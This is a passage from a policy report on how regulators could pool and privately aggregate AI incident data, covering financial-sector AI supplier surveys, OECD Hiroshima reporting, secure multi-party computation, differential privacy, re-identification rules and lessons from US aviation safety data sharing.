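The best public figures the FSB found come from surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA. In 2024, outside suppliers provided 33% of AI uses in UK financial services, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of the suppliers firms named, up from 18%. This suggests growing concentration, but the share is based on how often firms named each supplier, so it is a poor measure of how much they use each model. Firms rated only about 16% of externally supplied uses as highly material, so most of this dependence did not yet seem critical in 2024.

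The data are thinner elsewhere. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected some data on AI adoption, but fewer than half collected it annually and none more often. Many surveys were voluntary, which may skew the results towards firms that are willing to answer. The authorities used different definitions of AI, and a few had none.

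Firms also disagreed about what counts as an outside model. Some that bought and modified a model reported it as "third-party", while others called it "internally developed". Two banks running the same model could therefore give opposite answers about whether they depend on an outside supplier. Adding up such answers would understate the concentration the indicator is meant to measure.

The surveys have their largest gaps on the hardest systemic questions. Authorities that asked about criticality mostly relied on firms' own judgment, and the FSB found little evidence that any had examined substitutability in depth. The surveys generally left out AI suppliers, which often fall outside financial regulation. A bank may also not know which model or cloud service its software supplier uses. If 15 banks name one supplier, another 15 name a second, and both suppliers run the same model, the survey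 would show two moderate dependencies instead of one that covers 30 banks.

The FSB says that there are no direct indicators yet of similar responses in markets. It suggests substitutes, such as the number of firms using each popular model. It also points to a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variability and trading costs. An outage is a rough experiment because all users lose the model at once, so researchers can see whether the market behaves differently without it.

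Officials have since become more worried about shared dependence. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, had urged firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in November of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". In June the FSB (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for adopting AI, but they are addressed to financial firms and their boards, not to the authorities that have to compare firms' data.

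### What companies report under the G7 code

In 2023, the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a scheme in which organisations publish reports on how they follow the code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the scheme's questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover policies and practices in areas such as risk assessment and incident reporting.

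The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asks almost entirely about process. It asks whether an organisation uses incident reports to identify risks and metrics to evaluate them, but not how many incidents it had or what the metrics showed. It also doesn't ask for the number of uses, which an overseer would need to calculate an incident rate, or for a list of customers and suppliers, which would reveal shared dependence.

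Even the answers about process are hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined company policies with details of specific models, and one focused on specific models. Most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned to do, and few included figures such as error rates. A count of the companies that test their models in a certain way would therefore include some that only plan to.

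Some of this variety was deliberate. The OECD left the questions open so that very different organisations could take part, and three of the 24 had fewer than ten employees. Bogen and colleagues suggest clearer guidance for each type of organisation, more quantitative measurements and a note of which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. They add that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices.

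In May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a second version, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it. The new version keeps the seven original sections but replaces free text with a mixture of multiple-choice and written answers, according to *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*, the Japanese communications ministry's guide for organisations joining the scheme (総務省, 2026). These changes should make it possible to count how many organisations of each type report a given practice.

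Those answers may not be true. In *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its instructions for the pilot of the new version, the OECD said it would check that participants were eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but would "not assess or verify the substance of submissions". It can remove an organisation found to have given inaccurate information, but someone else would probably have to discover the inaccuracy.

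### When organisations manage the metric

An organisation judged by a metric has a reason to improve the metric instead of what it measures, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A company could lower its reported incident rate by narrowing its definition of an incident, counting each call to a model as a separate use, or searching less thoroughly for incidents. It could do any of these without an outright lie, but each undermines one of the conditions for adding figures together.

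There is limited evidence that AI companies raise their governance scores without improving their practices, but they clearly have the opportunity. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies "themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish", so a company could raise its score by publishing more without changing anything else. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Some may have had poor security, while others may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

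Concealment does less harm to a network if its rate stays constant. If all 40 organisations in the earlier example reported only half of their incidents, the expected total would be 2.4, or 4.8 if incidents doubled. An alarm set at six would sound falsely in about 4% of years and catch the doubling in about 35%, which is worse than with full reporting but still useful. If organisations hid a larger share as their incidents increased, for fear of standing out, the reported total might not rise at all.

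Random audits are one way to detect under-reporting. Suppose a hospital group processes 100,000 scans a year and the software misses 200 bleeds, of which the group reports only 50. An auditor who re-read 2,000 scans chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one unreported miss. The audit wouldn't show whether the group had hidden the miss or failed to notice it, but it would help correct the figure either way. It would also provide the estimate of reporting effort that the network needs anyway.

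Random sampling is much worse at detecting hidden events when they are rare. If the group had hidden two serious incidents among its 100,000 scans, the same audit would have only a 4% chance of finding at least one. An auditor would do better to look where serious incidents leave traces, such as patient complaints, insurance claims and software updates that the group hurriedly reversed.

Another response is to change the indicators, so that organisations can't spend years learning how to look good on a fixed set. But pooling depends on knowing an indicator's normal rate, which has to be established again whenever the definition changes. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the OECD scheme combine a stable core of questions with modules that the OECD can update. A network could do the same with numerical indicators, and collect both the old and new versions of an indicator for a year or two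 before dropping the old one. It could also require organisations to keep records on 20 indicators but ask for only five, chosen at random each quarter. A company that wanted to flatter its results would then have to manipulate all 20, although honest companies would also have the extra work of recording them.

The incentive also depends on what the network does with the figures. A published ranking rewards each company for looking better than its rivals, as in the example of Hospital A and Hospital B. Companies would have less reason to manage their numbers if the network published only sector totals, though they might still worry about who could see their individual figures.

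## Combining figures without revealing each organisation's own

A network can calculate the total number of incidents in a sector even if companies won't show one another their own counts. It can do this in three ways, which differ in who learns what.

| Design | What each contributor sends | What the central body learns | What the other contributors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | Its full records | Everything | The published totals |
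| Local computation | A summary it has worked out itself | Each contributor's summary | The published totals |
| Secure multi-party computation | Random-looking parts of its figures | The agreed result | The agreed result |

A trusted third party is a body, separate from the contributors and the enforcement authority, that holds and analyses pooled data under agreed limits, as the nonprofit MITRE does with US airline data. Analysts who hold the full records can correct errors, remove duplicates and ask questions that nobody had planned. But a single theft could expose every contributor's data, and US authorities have accused some commercial aggregators of helping competitors to collude. Few bodies may be willing to take on the role. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) reports that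 when a Boston council set out to measure the city's wage gaps, no third party would at first risk receiving companies' raw salary data.

Local computation keeps records with the organisation that holds them. *Clio* (2024) describes a system at Anthropic that groups similar chatbot conversations and has a model write a description of each group, leaving out private information. An oversight body could read these descriptions without seeing any conversations. This protects the people in the records more than it protects the company, because the oversight body still sees any figures the company submits, such as its monthly incident count.

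Summaries can also leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract it, points out that a single record can strongly influence an ordinary summary of a group. *Urania* (2025) proposes a safer system, which counts keywords in each group of conversations, adds random noise to the counts and has a model write the summary from the keywords alone.

### Adding up secret numbers

Secure multi-party computation methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Additive secret sharing is one of the simplest. Suppose developers A, B and C had 7, 12 and 4 incidents last quarter. They agree to calculate modulo 100, which here means keeping only the last two digits of any sum.

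1. Each developer splits its count into three parts. A picks 81 and 91 at random and then needs 35, because 35 + 81 + 91 = 207, which becomes 7.
2. Each developer keeps one part and privately sends one to each of the others.
3. Each developer adds up the three parts it now holds and announces the result.
4. Anyone can add the three announced numbers to get the total.

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
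|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 35 | 81 | 91 | 7 |
| B's count | 58 | 20 | 34 | 12 |
| C's count | 62 | 77 | 65 | 4 |
| Announced | 55 | 78 | 90 | **23** |

B holds 81, a part of A's count that A chose at random. Even someone who held two of A's three parts would learn nothing about the count, since the missing part could bring the sum to any number from 0 to 99. The modulus must be larger than any possible total, because with a modulus of 100, a true total of 123 would appear as 23. Real systems use far larger numbers.

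Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, proposed a closely related method after the financial crisis. Regulators had lacked data on how much risk banks were taking together, and banks regarded the data as trade secrets. Each pair of banks exchanges random numbers. Each bank then adds the numbers it received to its own figure, subtracts the ones it gave out and publishes the result. Every random number is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel in the total.

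Abbe and colleagues demonstrated this with the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The loan figures were already public, so the exercise tested the arithmetic but not whether banks would be willing to take part. Each bank's masked series looked like noise, but the three added up to the exact total. The method needs only two rounds of messages, and Abbe and colleagues expected it to run very quickly even with several thousand participants.

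Secure sums can also measure market concentration. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure, is the sum of firms' squared market shares. One secure sum gives the size of the market, so each firm can work out its own share, and a second adds up the squared shares. Related protocols compute the average correlation between firms' holdings, which could help show whether AI traders respond alike.

An AI oversight network could adapt the same sum to track shared suppliers. Each of 40 banks would mark every AI model on a list with 1 if it depends on that model and 0 if it doesn't. The totals might show that 25 banks depend on one model, without showing which 25.

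### Two systems that companies have used

The Boston council eventually used secure computation. As Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains, each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals. It sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent party. That party adds up the random numbers from all the companies and gives the university only their sum. The university subtracts this from the sum of the disguised totals to get the true total. The university could see one company's figures only if the independent party colluded with it.

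In 2017 the study covered 114 companies and 166,705 employees, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. Lapets and colleagues report that white women earned 75 cents for every dollar a white man earned, and that the overall gender gap was wider than federal statistics had suggested. Companies needed only a web browser and could log off after submitting their figures. Lapets and colleagues also credit the method's simplicity, which let them explain it to people with no technical training. Massachusetts has since chosen the university to build a statewide version, under a law that requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit wage data.

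Security failures are more awkward to share than wages. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* describes SCRAM, a system Lo later helped develop for pooling data on companies' losses from cyberattacks. Seven large companies contributed encrypted data on 50 incidents. The system computed the results without decrypting the inputs, and all seven companies then had to use their own secret keys to unlock the answer.

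SCRAM found that attacks through unauthorised network ports caused many of the most expensive losses, even though every company said it blocked such ports. A survey of company practices would have missed this. The researchers said they would need 70 or 80 companies to put a price on the risk of a particular defence failing. A network of hospitals or banks could reach that number, but there are not that many frontier developers.

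No published project appears to have pooled incident counts from competing AI developers in this way, and the closest trials protect other kinds of information. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined placed a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from outsiders. The enclave issued certificates proving that it had run only the test code that both Anthropic and the institute had approved. The test took under two hours, but it involved no secret material, because the model was GPT-2, which had long been public, and the questions were public too.

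*BinaryShield* (2025) proposes that AI services warn one another about threats by sharing fingerprints, each a string of ones and zeros derived from a threat that one service has seen. The system randomly flips some digits before a fingerprint leaves the service, so no central body has to be trusted with the original. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) studies whether users would accept the use of secure computation to check AI systems for unfair treatment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists privacy and the infrastructure for sharing findings among the main challenges in tracking how people use AI.

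### What the total reveals

Secure computation hides each organisation's figure but shows every participant the total. B knows that 12 of the 23 incidents were its own, so it can work out that A and C had 11 between them. If A and B share their figures, they can subtract 7 and 12 from 23 and learn that C had 4. Any two of the three can work out the third's figure this way. Stronger encryption would not prevent this, because the three agreed to reveal the total. Abbe and colleagues prove that a participant learns only the total and what it can infer from the total and its own figure, assuming that participants neither cheat nor collude.

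A member's count can be exposed even if the others don't conspire. If A and B published their incident counts, perhaps because a law required it, any reader could subtract them from the total to get C's. If the network published a quarter's total and then updated it to include one developer's late figures, the difference would reveal those figures. Breaking down the total increases the risk. If only one member sells a video model, the combined count of video incidents is that member's own.

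In a network of 60 hospitals, 59 would have to pool their figures to work out the remaining hospital's, which is unlikely enough to be a minor concern. The risk is greater in a network of five frontier developers, because only four would have to do so and some of them may already know a good deal about one another from shared staff, customers and suppliers.

Statistics that look harmless separately can also reveal individual organisations' figures when combined. Suppose the network publishes the highest count, 12, as well as the total of 23. C knows that it had 4 incidents, so the other two had 19 between them. One of them had 12, so the other must have had 7. C has worked out both figures by itself, although it doesn't know which is whose.

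*Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024) applied linear programming, a method for finding the values that fit a set of constraints, to SCRAM's results. It found that the results revealed sensitive information about individual companies, even though the encryption had worked as intended.

### Adding noise to the answer

Differential privacy addresses this leak by adding a measured amount of random noise to a published figure, so the figure reveals little about any one contributor or event. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, describes the original design, in which a trusted server holds the data and adds the noise. The parties could instead add the noise inside a secure computation, so that nobody would see the exact total.

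A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual definition, under which adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small permitted chance of failure. In the simplest version, that chance is zero. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so an observer who was 50% sure that a particular incident had happened could be at most about 73% sure after seeing the published figure.

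The amount of noise depends on epsilon and on the sensitivity, which is the most that the hidden item could change the true answer:

noise scale = sensitivity / ε

If the noise follows the commonly used Laplace distribution, the chance that it exceeds *t* in either direction is e^(−*t*/scale). For the developers' total of 23, that chance varies greatly depending on what the noise is meant to hide.

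| What the noise hides | Sensitivity | Noise scale at ε = 1 | Range of the published figure, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 1 | 20 to 26 |
| A whole organisation with up to 20 incidents | 20 | 20 | −37 to 83 |

Hiding a single incident distorts the total only slightly, but it doesn't solve the developers' problem, because a rival could still estimate C's count to within about three. Hiding an organisation's entire count requires so much noise that the published total would be negative about one time in six, and nobody could tell from it whether incidents had doubled.

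In a large network, the same protection distorts the total much less, because the noise doesn't grow with the number of contributors. If 600 organisations averaged as many incidents as the three developers, their total would be about 4,600, and noise of up to 60 either way would change it by little more than 1%. Differential privacy therefore works much better for hospitals, banks and employers than for frontier developers.

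The network must also set the limit of 20 in advance. If a developer had 35 incidents, the system would count only 20 of them, and the total would understate the problem just when one company was doing unusually badly. A higher limit would avoid this but require more noise.

Each figure the network publishes weakens the privacy protection. If each developer can contribute up to 20 incidents a month, and the network divides a yearly ε of 1 equally among 12 monthly figures, each figure gets an ε of 1/12 and noise of scale 240. Quarterly figures would need noise of the same scale, because each would get an ε of 1/4 but could include up to 60 incidents from each developer. The noise would be smaller relative to a three-month total, but warnings would arrive later.

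Magrefty concluded that existing privacy methods were inadequate for datasets as small as SCRAM's and proposed two alternatives. One turns each company's number into a series of yes-or-no questions and randomises some of the answers. The other groups similar values and publishes summary statistics for each group. Both still reduce accuracy somewhat to protect privacy.

A small network could publish less instead. Three developers could use secure computation to learn only whether their total had passed 40. In most quarters, the result would then reveal very little about any of them. C would still learn from a "yes" that A and B had many incidents between them, but a total that high would give the network a reason to share this information.

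Buyers of privacy software should check which of these guarantees they are getting. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature but says a lack of standards can make it hard to use well. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on judging vendors' promises. In a network, a promise to hide "any record" could cover one incident or everything a company has submitted, and in the example the noise differs twentyfold between the two.

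### False figures

If C typed 40 instead of 4, the total would be 59, and nobody could see where the mistake was. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one company in the SCRAM study entered its data in the wrong format, which harmed the analysis. Lapets and colleagues say that it is often impossible to recover from an incorrect submission. In a second Boston project, on nine companies' spending with minority-owned businesses, one company's figure was above the system's maximum of about 4.3 billion. The team repaired the calculation, but in doing so learned that the company's figure was above the maximum. This did little harm because public earnings reports already implied it.

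Deliberate lies are harder to deal with. Abbe and colleagues concede that their method cannot guarantee truthful inputs, and call for random inspections and severe penalties, as with ordinary reporting. They also argue companies would have little reason to lie, because nobody would see their individual figures. That argument is weaker for AI incidents, because a high sector total could bring new rules for every developer. Each would therefore have a reason to understate its count even if its own figure stayed secret.

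A federated network helps here because oversight bodies would enter the figures, and each can inspect its own organisations' records first. It also reduces the subtraction problem. If twelve bodies each enter one figure for five hospitals, eleven of them acting together could learn only the twelfth body's subtotal. This helps less with frontier developers, since a body that oversees just one of them would enter that company's own count.

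Outsiders could also submit false reports to learn about a rival. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warn that someone could combine carefully crafted reports with published totals to infer details of a competitor's incident. Suppose a network publishes a category only when it contains at least five reports. A company could file four fake reports in a rare category. If the category then appeared, someone else must have filed a real one. Checking that each report comes from a known organisation and describes a real event would make this much harder, but it requires someone to see the report.

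### Reports in plain language

Counts show that something has changed, but investigators usually need a description to find out why. Twelve oversight bodies can add up their reports of a category such as "missed bleed", but a description such as "missed a small bleed near the skull, two days after the update" is more useful and much more likely to reveal which hospital wrote it.

De-identification removes the details that would show which organisation or person a record came from. Language models have made this much harder with free text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), AI agents with web access tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews. They named 11 and appeared to get nine right, although the researchers had no definitive list to check against. In related tests on online profiles, each attempt cost $1 to $4.

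In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built 822 artificial interviews around public information about real people, so they could check the models' answers. The five best-performing set-ups each identified 47–48% of the interviewees. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that models could identify, at least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also be a poor defence in a safety report, because investigators need the facts.

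Both studies tried to identify people, not organisations, and neither used incident reports. Organisations may be easier to identify in one respect, because there are far fewer of them. Someone who reads that a chatbot failed for three hours on a particular Tuesday might only need to check five companies' public status pages to work out whose it was.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report proposing that insurers lead the pooling of AI incident data, calls anonymising and aggregating the data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". This is plausible for claims from thousands of insured businesses, where adding noise distorts the totals little and most incidents resemble many others, but much less plausible for detailed reports from a handful of developers.

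Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standard reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that each contains many reports. If the categories are too fine, a rare combination can identify the reporter, or a system that adds noise or suppresses small counts may hide that combination altogether. But a new kind of failure is likely to be rare at first and to fit no existing category. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the balance between fixed categories and free text as an unsolved problem.

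The oversight bodies in a federated network keep their own records, so they could share only the categories and go back to the full descriptions if the pooled figures gave them a reason to.

### When someone may reopen the records

Suppose the three developers' total rises from 23 to 50 in one quarter. Nobody can tell from the total alone whether one developer had a serious failure or all three installed the same faulty component. To investigate, the network needs rules for conditional re-identification, which means revealing the source of a record only when agreed conditions are met.

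Pustozerova and colleagues suggest matching the detail in a report to its purpose, with separate levels for public release, for reproducing an incident and for court cases. A network could apply the same principle to an alarm and move to the next step only if the last one failed to explain the rise:

1. **Ask another joint question.** The members run a second secure sum, for example of incidents that followed a particular supplier's update. Nobody opens a record.
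2. **Ask the oversight bodies.** Each body checks the full records of its own organisations and replies without naming them.
3. **Open selected details.** Investigators see software versions and dates from the relevant records, but not names.
4. **Identify the organisation.** Investigators learn the name if someone has to contact that organisation to prevent harm.

The conditions for the last two steps should be in writing before anyone contributes data. They should cover how large a rise justifies opening records, who decides, who may see the results, when those people must delete them, and whether a regulator may use what it learns to punish the company. The organisation should be told when someone opens its records, unless a warning would let it destroy evidence. An alarm that sounds by chance in 11% of years, like one in the earlier example of 40 organisations, could justify another joint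 question but not naming a company.

Cryptography can enforce the decision about who may open a record. Threshold secret sharing can split a key among five holders so that any three can rebuild it, while two together learn nothing about it. In one scheme, the key is the height at which a random parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but two are consistent with a crossing at any height. The holders might be two oversight bodies, a university, an industry representative and a retired judge, so that no single interest could open a record or block its opening.

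The main objection is that any power to reopen records weakens the trust that persuaded companies to contribute. A company's lawyers will plan as if any record that could be opened will be. The conditions for opening records could also loosen over time, especially after a scandal, and a court might order the key-holders to open them despite the network's promises. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cite the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

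SCRAM's approach would reassure companies most, because no result appears unless every contributor helps to unlock it. But if a network used the same rule for reopening records, the company that caused the problem could veto the investigation. A rule that let any three of five parties unlock the records would remove that veto, but companies would trust it somewhat less.

How serious that drawback is depends on which incidents companies would then leave out. Steady under-reporting would weaken the network's alarms without making them useless. But companies that fear identification would probably hold back their most serious incidents first, and no level of participation would make up for losing those. A network could reduce this risk by relying on joint questions and the oversight bodies' own checks wherever possible, and by opening records only for severe or spreading harm. Nobody appears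 to have tested such rules with AI companies, so the size of the effect on reporting is unknown.

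## Voluntary, protected data sharing: the experience of aviation

Since 1976, US aviation has collected safety data by promising confidentiality. Pilots and airlines hand over records of their own mistakes, and the authorities agree to limit how they use them. Nearly every airline now takes part, and the pooled data have led to some safety improvements. But several databases had recorded signs of danger for years before two aircraft collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

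### How the US system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA in 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report to it. NASA runs the system, so people don't have to report their own mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes how reports are handled in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Experts screen each report and, if it describes an urgent hazard, warn the people concerned. Analysts then merge reports of the same event, remove identifying details, code the reports by type and add them to a public database.

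Airlines run two programmes of their own. In the Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report safety problems to a committee of managers, union representatives and safety overseers. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance, airlines routinely analyse data from aircraft recorders, which can reveal events that no pilot reported. Air traffic controllers have a reporting programme modelled on the airlines'.

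In 2007 the FAA began combining these sources in Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The nonprofit MITRE acts as the trusted third party. According to *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, airlines remove the names of crews and companies before sending their data. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE on how MITRE may store, use and share the data. Airlines can log in to compare their performance with combined figures for similar airlines.

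A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis. The board sends findings on commercial flights to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry that decides whether either should act.

The legal protections are narrower than a general promise of immunity.

| Data | Protection | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to NASA | A federal rule, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using them in enforcement | Excludes accidents and criminal offences |
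| Airline employees' reports | Accepted reports cannot be the basis for discipline, and 14 CFR Part 193 protects them from public disclosure | The report must be timely and detailed, and any violation inadvertent; gross negligence, apparent crime, drug or alcohol use and deliberate falsification disqualify it |
| Controllers' reports | Accepted reports cannot be the basis for discipline | Same conditions as for airline employees |
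| Airlines' flight data | 14 CFR 13.401 bars the FAA from using data from approved programmes in enforcement against the airline or its employees | Excludes criminal and deliberate acts |
| Data held in ASIAS | Agreements with MITRE and the board's approval of each analysis | Protection depends partly on contracts, not only on law |

The rule on NASA reports protects only the report, so the FAA can still pursue a violation if radar shows that a pilot entered forbidden airspace.

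ASIAS also restricts what accident investigators can see. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request information only about specific US airline accidents. The ASIAS board must approve each request, and it must review and approve the information before the NTSB may publish it.

### From local reports to a national fix

The 2013 audit describes one case in which the system worked as intended. Reports showed a rise in false or overcautious terrain warnings in Northern California. These warnings sound when a plane is in danger of hitting the ground, and a crew that hears too many false ones may hesitate when one is real.

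ASIAS studied the problem, and analysts used the findings to identify other places across the country where the warnings were frequent. The FAA then developed a safety measure to reduce or eliminate the warnings, and the measure became part of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's national programme.

Pooling helped because an airline could see the warnings on its own flights but not whether other airlines were getting them. The auditors didn't report how many warnings the measure prevented, so the case shows that pooled data can lead to action but not how much safer that action made flying.

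### How much safety the data have bought

ASIAS can explain little of the 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008, which supporters of the aviation model often quote, because it began only in 2007, with 11 airlines. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1998, is a more plausible contributor, but it worked largely by studying the causes of past accidents. If its work was responsible, the fall is evidence for joint action by government and industry on known dangers rather than for pooling confidential data to find new ones.

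A more direct measure is how many safety improvements came from the pooled data. The DOT Office of Inspector General counted 76 improvements that the team had identified since 2007. Five of them, or about 7%, resulted from confidential ASIAS data. In its reply to the auditors, the FAA credited the programme with helping it and the team adopt 16 major safety initiatives. The auditors and the FAA may have assigned credit differently, and neither count shows how many accidents the measures prevented.

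Accident rates are unlikely to show whether data sharing has made flying safer. Fatal airline crashes are so rare that even a large change in risk could take decades to show, and almost every US airline now contributes data, so there is no good comparison group. The strongest evidence for this approach is that competing companies agreed to share sensitive records under it, and that at least a few fixes followed.

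### What the auditors found in 2013 and 2021

The inspector general examined ASIAS again in a follow-up audit (2021). Coverage had improved, but two other problems remained.

| | 2013 audit | 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 44 airlines, with 95% of airline operations | 41 airlines, with 99% of operations according to the FAA |
| Predicting risks before accidents | FAA plans ran to 2018 | Full capability not expected until 2025 |
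| Inspectors' access to confidential national trends | None routinely | Still none |

The 95% figure exaggerated how much MITRE could see. In 2013 ASIAS had recorder data for only about 41% of airline operations, because some airlines had no suitable programme and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. It had none for some aircraft types that each accounted for 100,000 to 360,000 flights a year. One airline captured only 60–75% of its data each month because it lacked staff to download the rest.

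Coverage outside the airlines was far thinner. By March 2013 only a few other operators were contributing, including two corporate operators and two flight schools. The auditors warned that different kinds of aircraft share the same airspace, such as airliners and helicopters around New York. The FAA planned to start a helicopter version of the programme by 2018. According to the NTSB, 15 helicopter organisations had joined ASIAS by 2024, but the Army had not.

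The dispute over inspectors' access shows how restricting the use of shared data can hinder oversight. In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts had access to the confidential data, and the agency said that airlines had never supplied the data for surveillance. Inspectors could therefore miss a fault common to one type of aircraft, even if the airline they oversaw flew that type. In a survey of inspectors and analysts, 74% of respondents who knew about ASIAS said information on national trends would improve their oversight. However, only 53% of those invited responded, and over a third of respondents had never heard of the programme.

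The FAA could have given inspectors national trends without breaching confidentiality, because trends need not identify individual airlines. It promised to provide them by 2010 and later moved the date to 2015. In 2013 it agreed to all of the auditors' recommendations on the subject, but the 2021 audit found that inspectors still had no access. This suggests that the airlines' need for secrecy was not the only obstacle.

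### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died.

The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The route passed beneath the approach to runway 33, where the jet was about to land. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern bank would have been about 75 feet below a plane on the normal descent path, and even closer further out over the river. The NTSB found that the helicopter was above the limit, probably because permitted errors in its altimeter system made it appear about 100 feet lower than it was.

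After the collision, investigators asked the FAA how often planes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, reports that the first estimates conflicted with later ones. The NTSB formed a group to find out what each database was counting.

| Event near the airport | Period | Total | Average |
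|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner and helicopter within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | 390 a month |
| Airliner and helicopter within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 | 2.2 a month |
| Plane within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 4,067 | 65.6 a month |
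| Plane within 500 feet of a helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 | 5.6 a month |
| Collision-avoidance alerts that tell pilots to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 | 366 | 15 a month |
| Airline pilots' written reports of close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | 18 a year |

The averages of 65.6 and 5.6 a month imply about 62 months of data, but the stated period is 86 months. Dividing the totals by 86 would give about 47 and 4 a month.

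All these figures could be accurate, because they describe different events. A nautical mile is about 6,000 feet, so the count of 390 a month includes many cases where a plane and a helicopter passed each other legally and safely. Controllers near the airport often allowed helicopter pilots to keep clear of other aircraft by sight, and the radar data don't show when controllers had allowed this. Tightening the limits to 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically removes more than 99% of the events.

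The alerts come from equipment that calculates whether two aircraft are on course to collide. The 15 a month include alerts caused by other planes as well as by helicopters. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases, and 56 of those were helicopters. Airlines' recorder data for 2021 to 2024 show about 1.6 alerts a month caused by helicopters.

Pilots file a written report only if they notice a close call and choose to report it. Under the widest definition of an encounter, there was roughly one pilot report for every 260 encounters. Most of those encounters probably didn't merit a report, so the ratio doesn't measure under-reporting, but it does show how many encounters would go undetected if a network relied on written reports alone.

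### Why the usual indicators looked normal

The FAA and ASIAS were monitoring collision risk across the country but had not identified Reagan National as unusual. From February 2020 to February 2025, planes near the airport received 13.9 climb-or-descend alerts per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. Reagan National ranked 114th among 257 airports.

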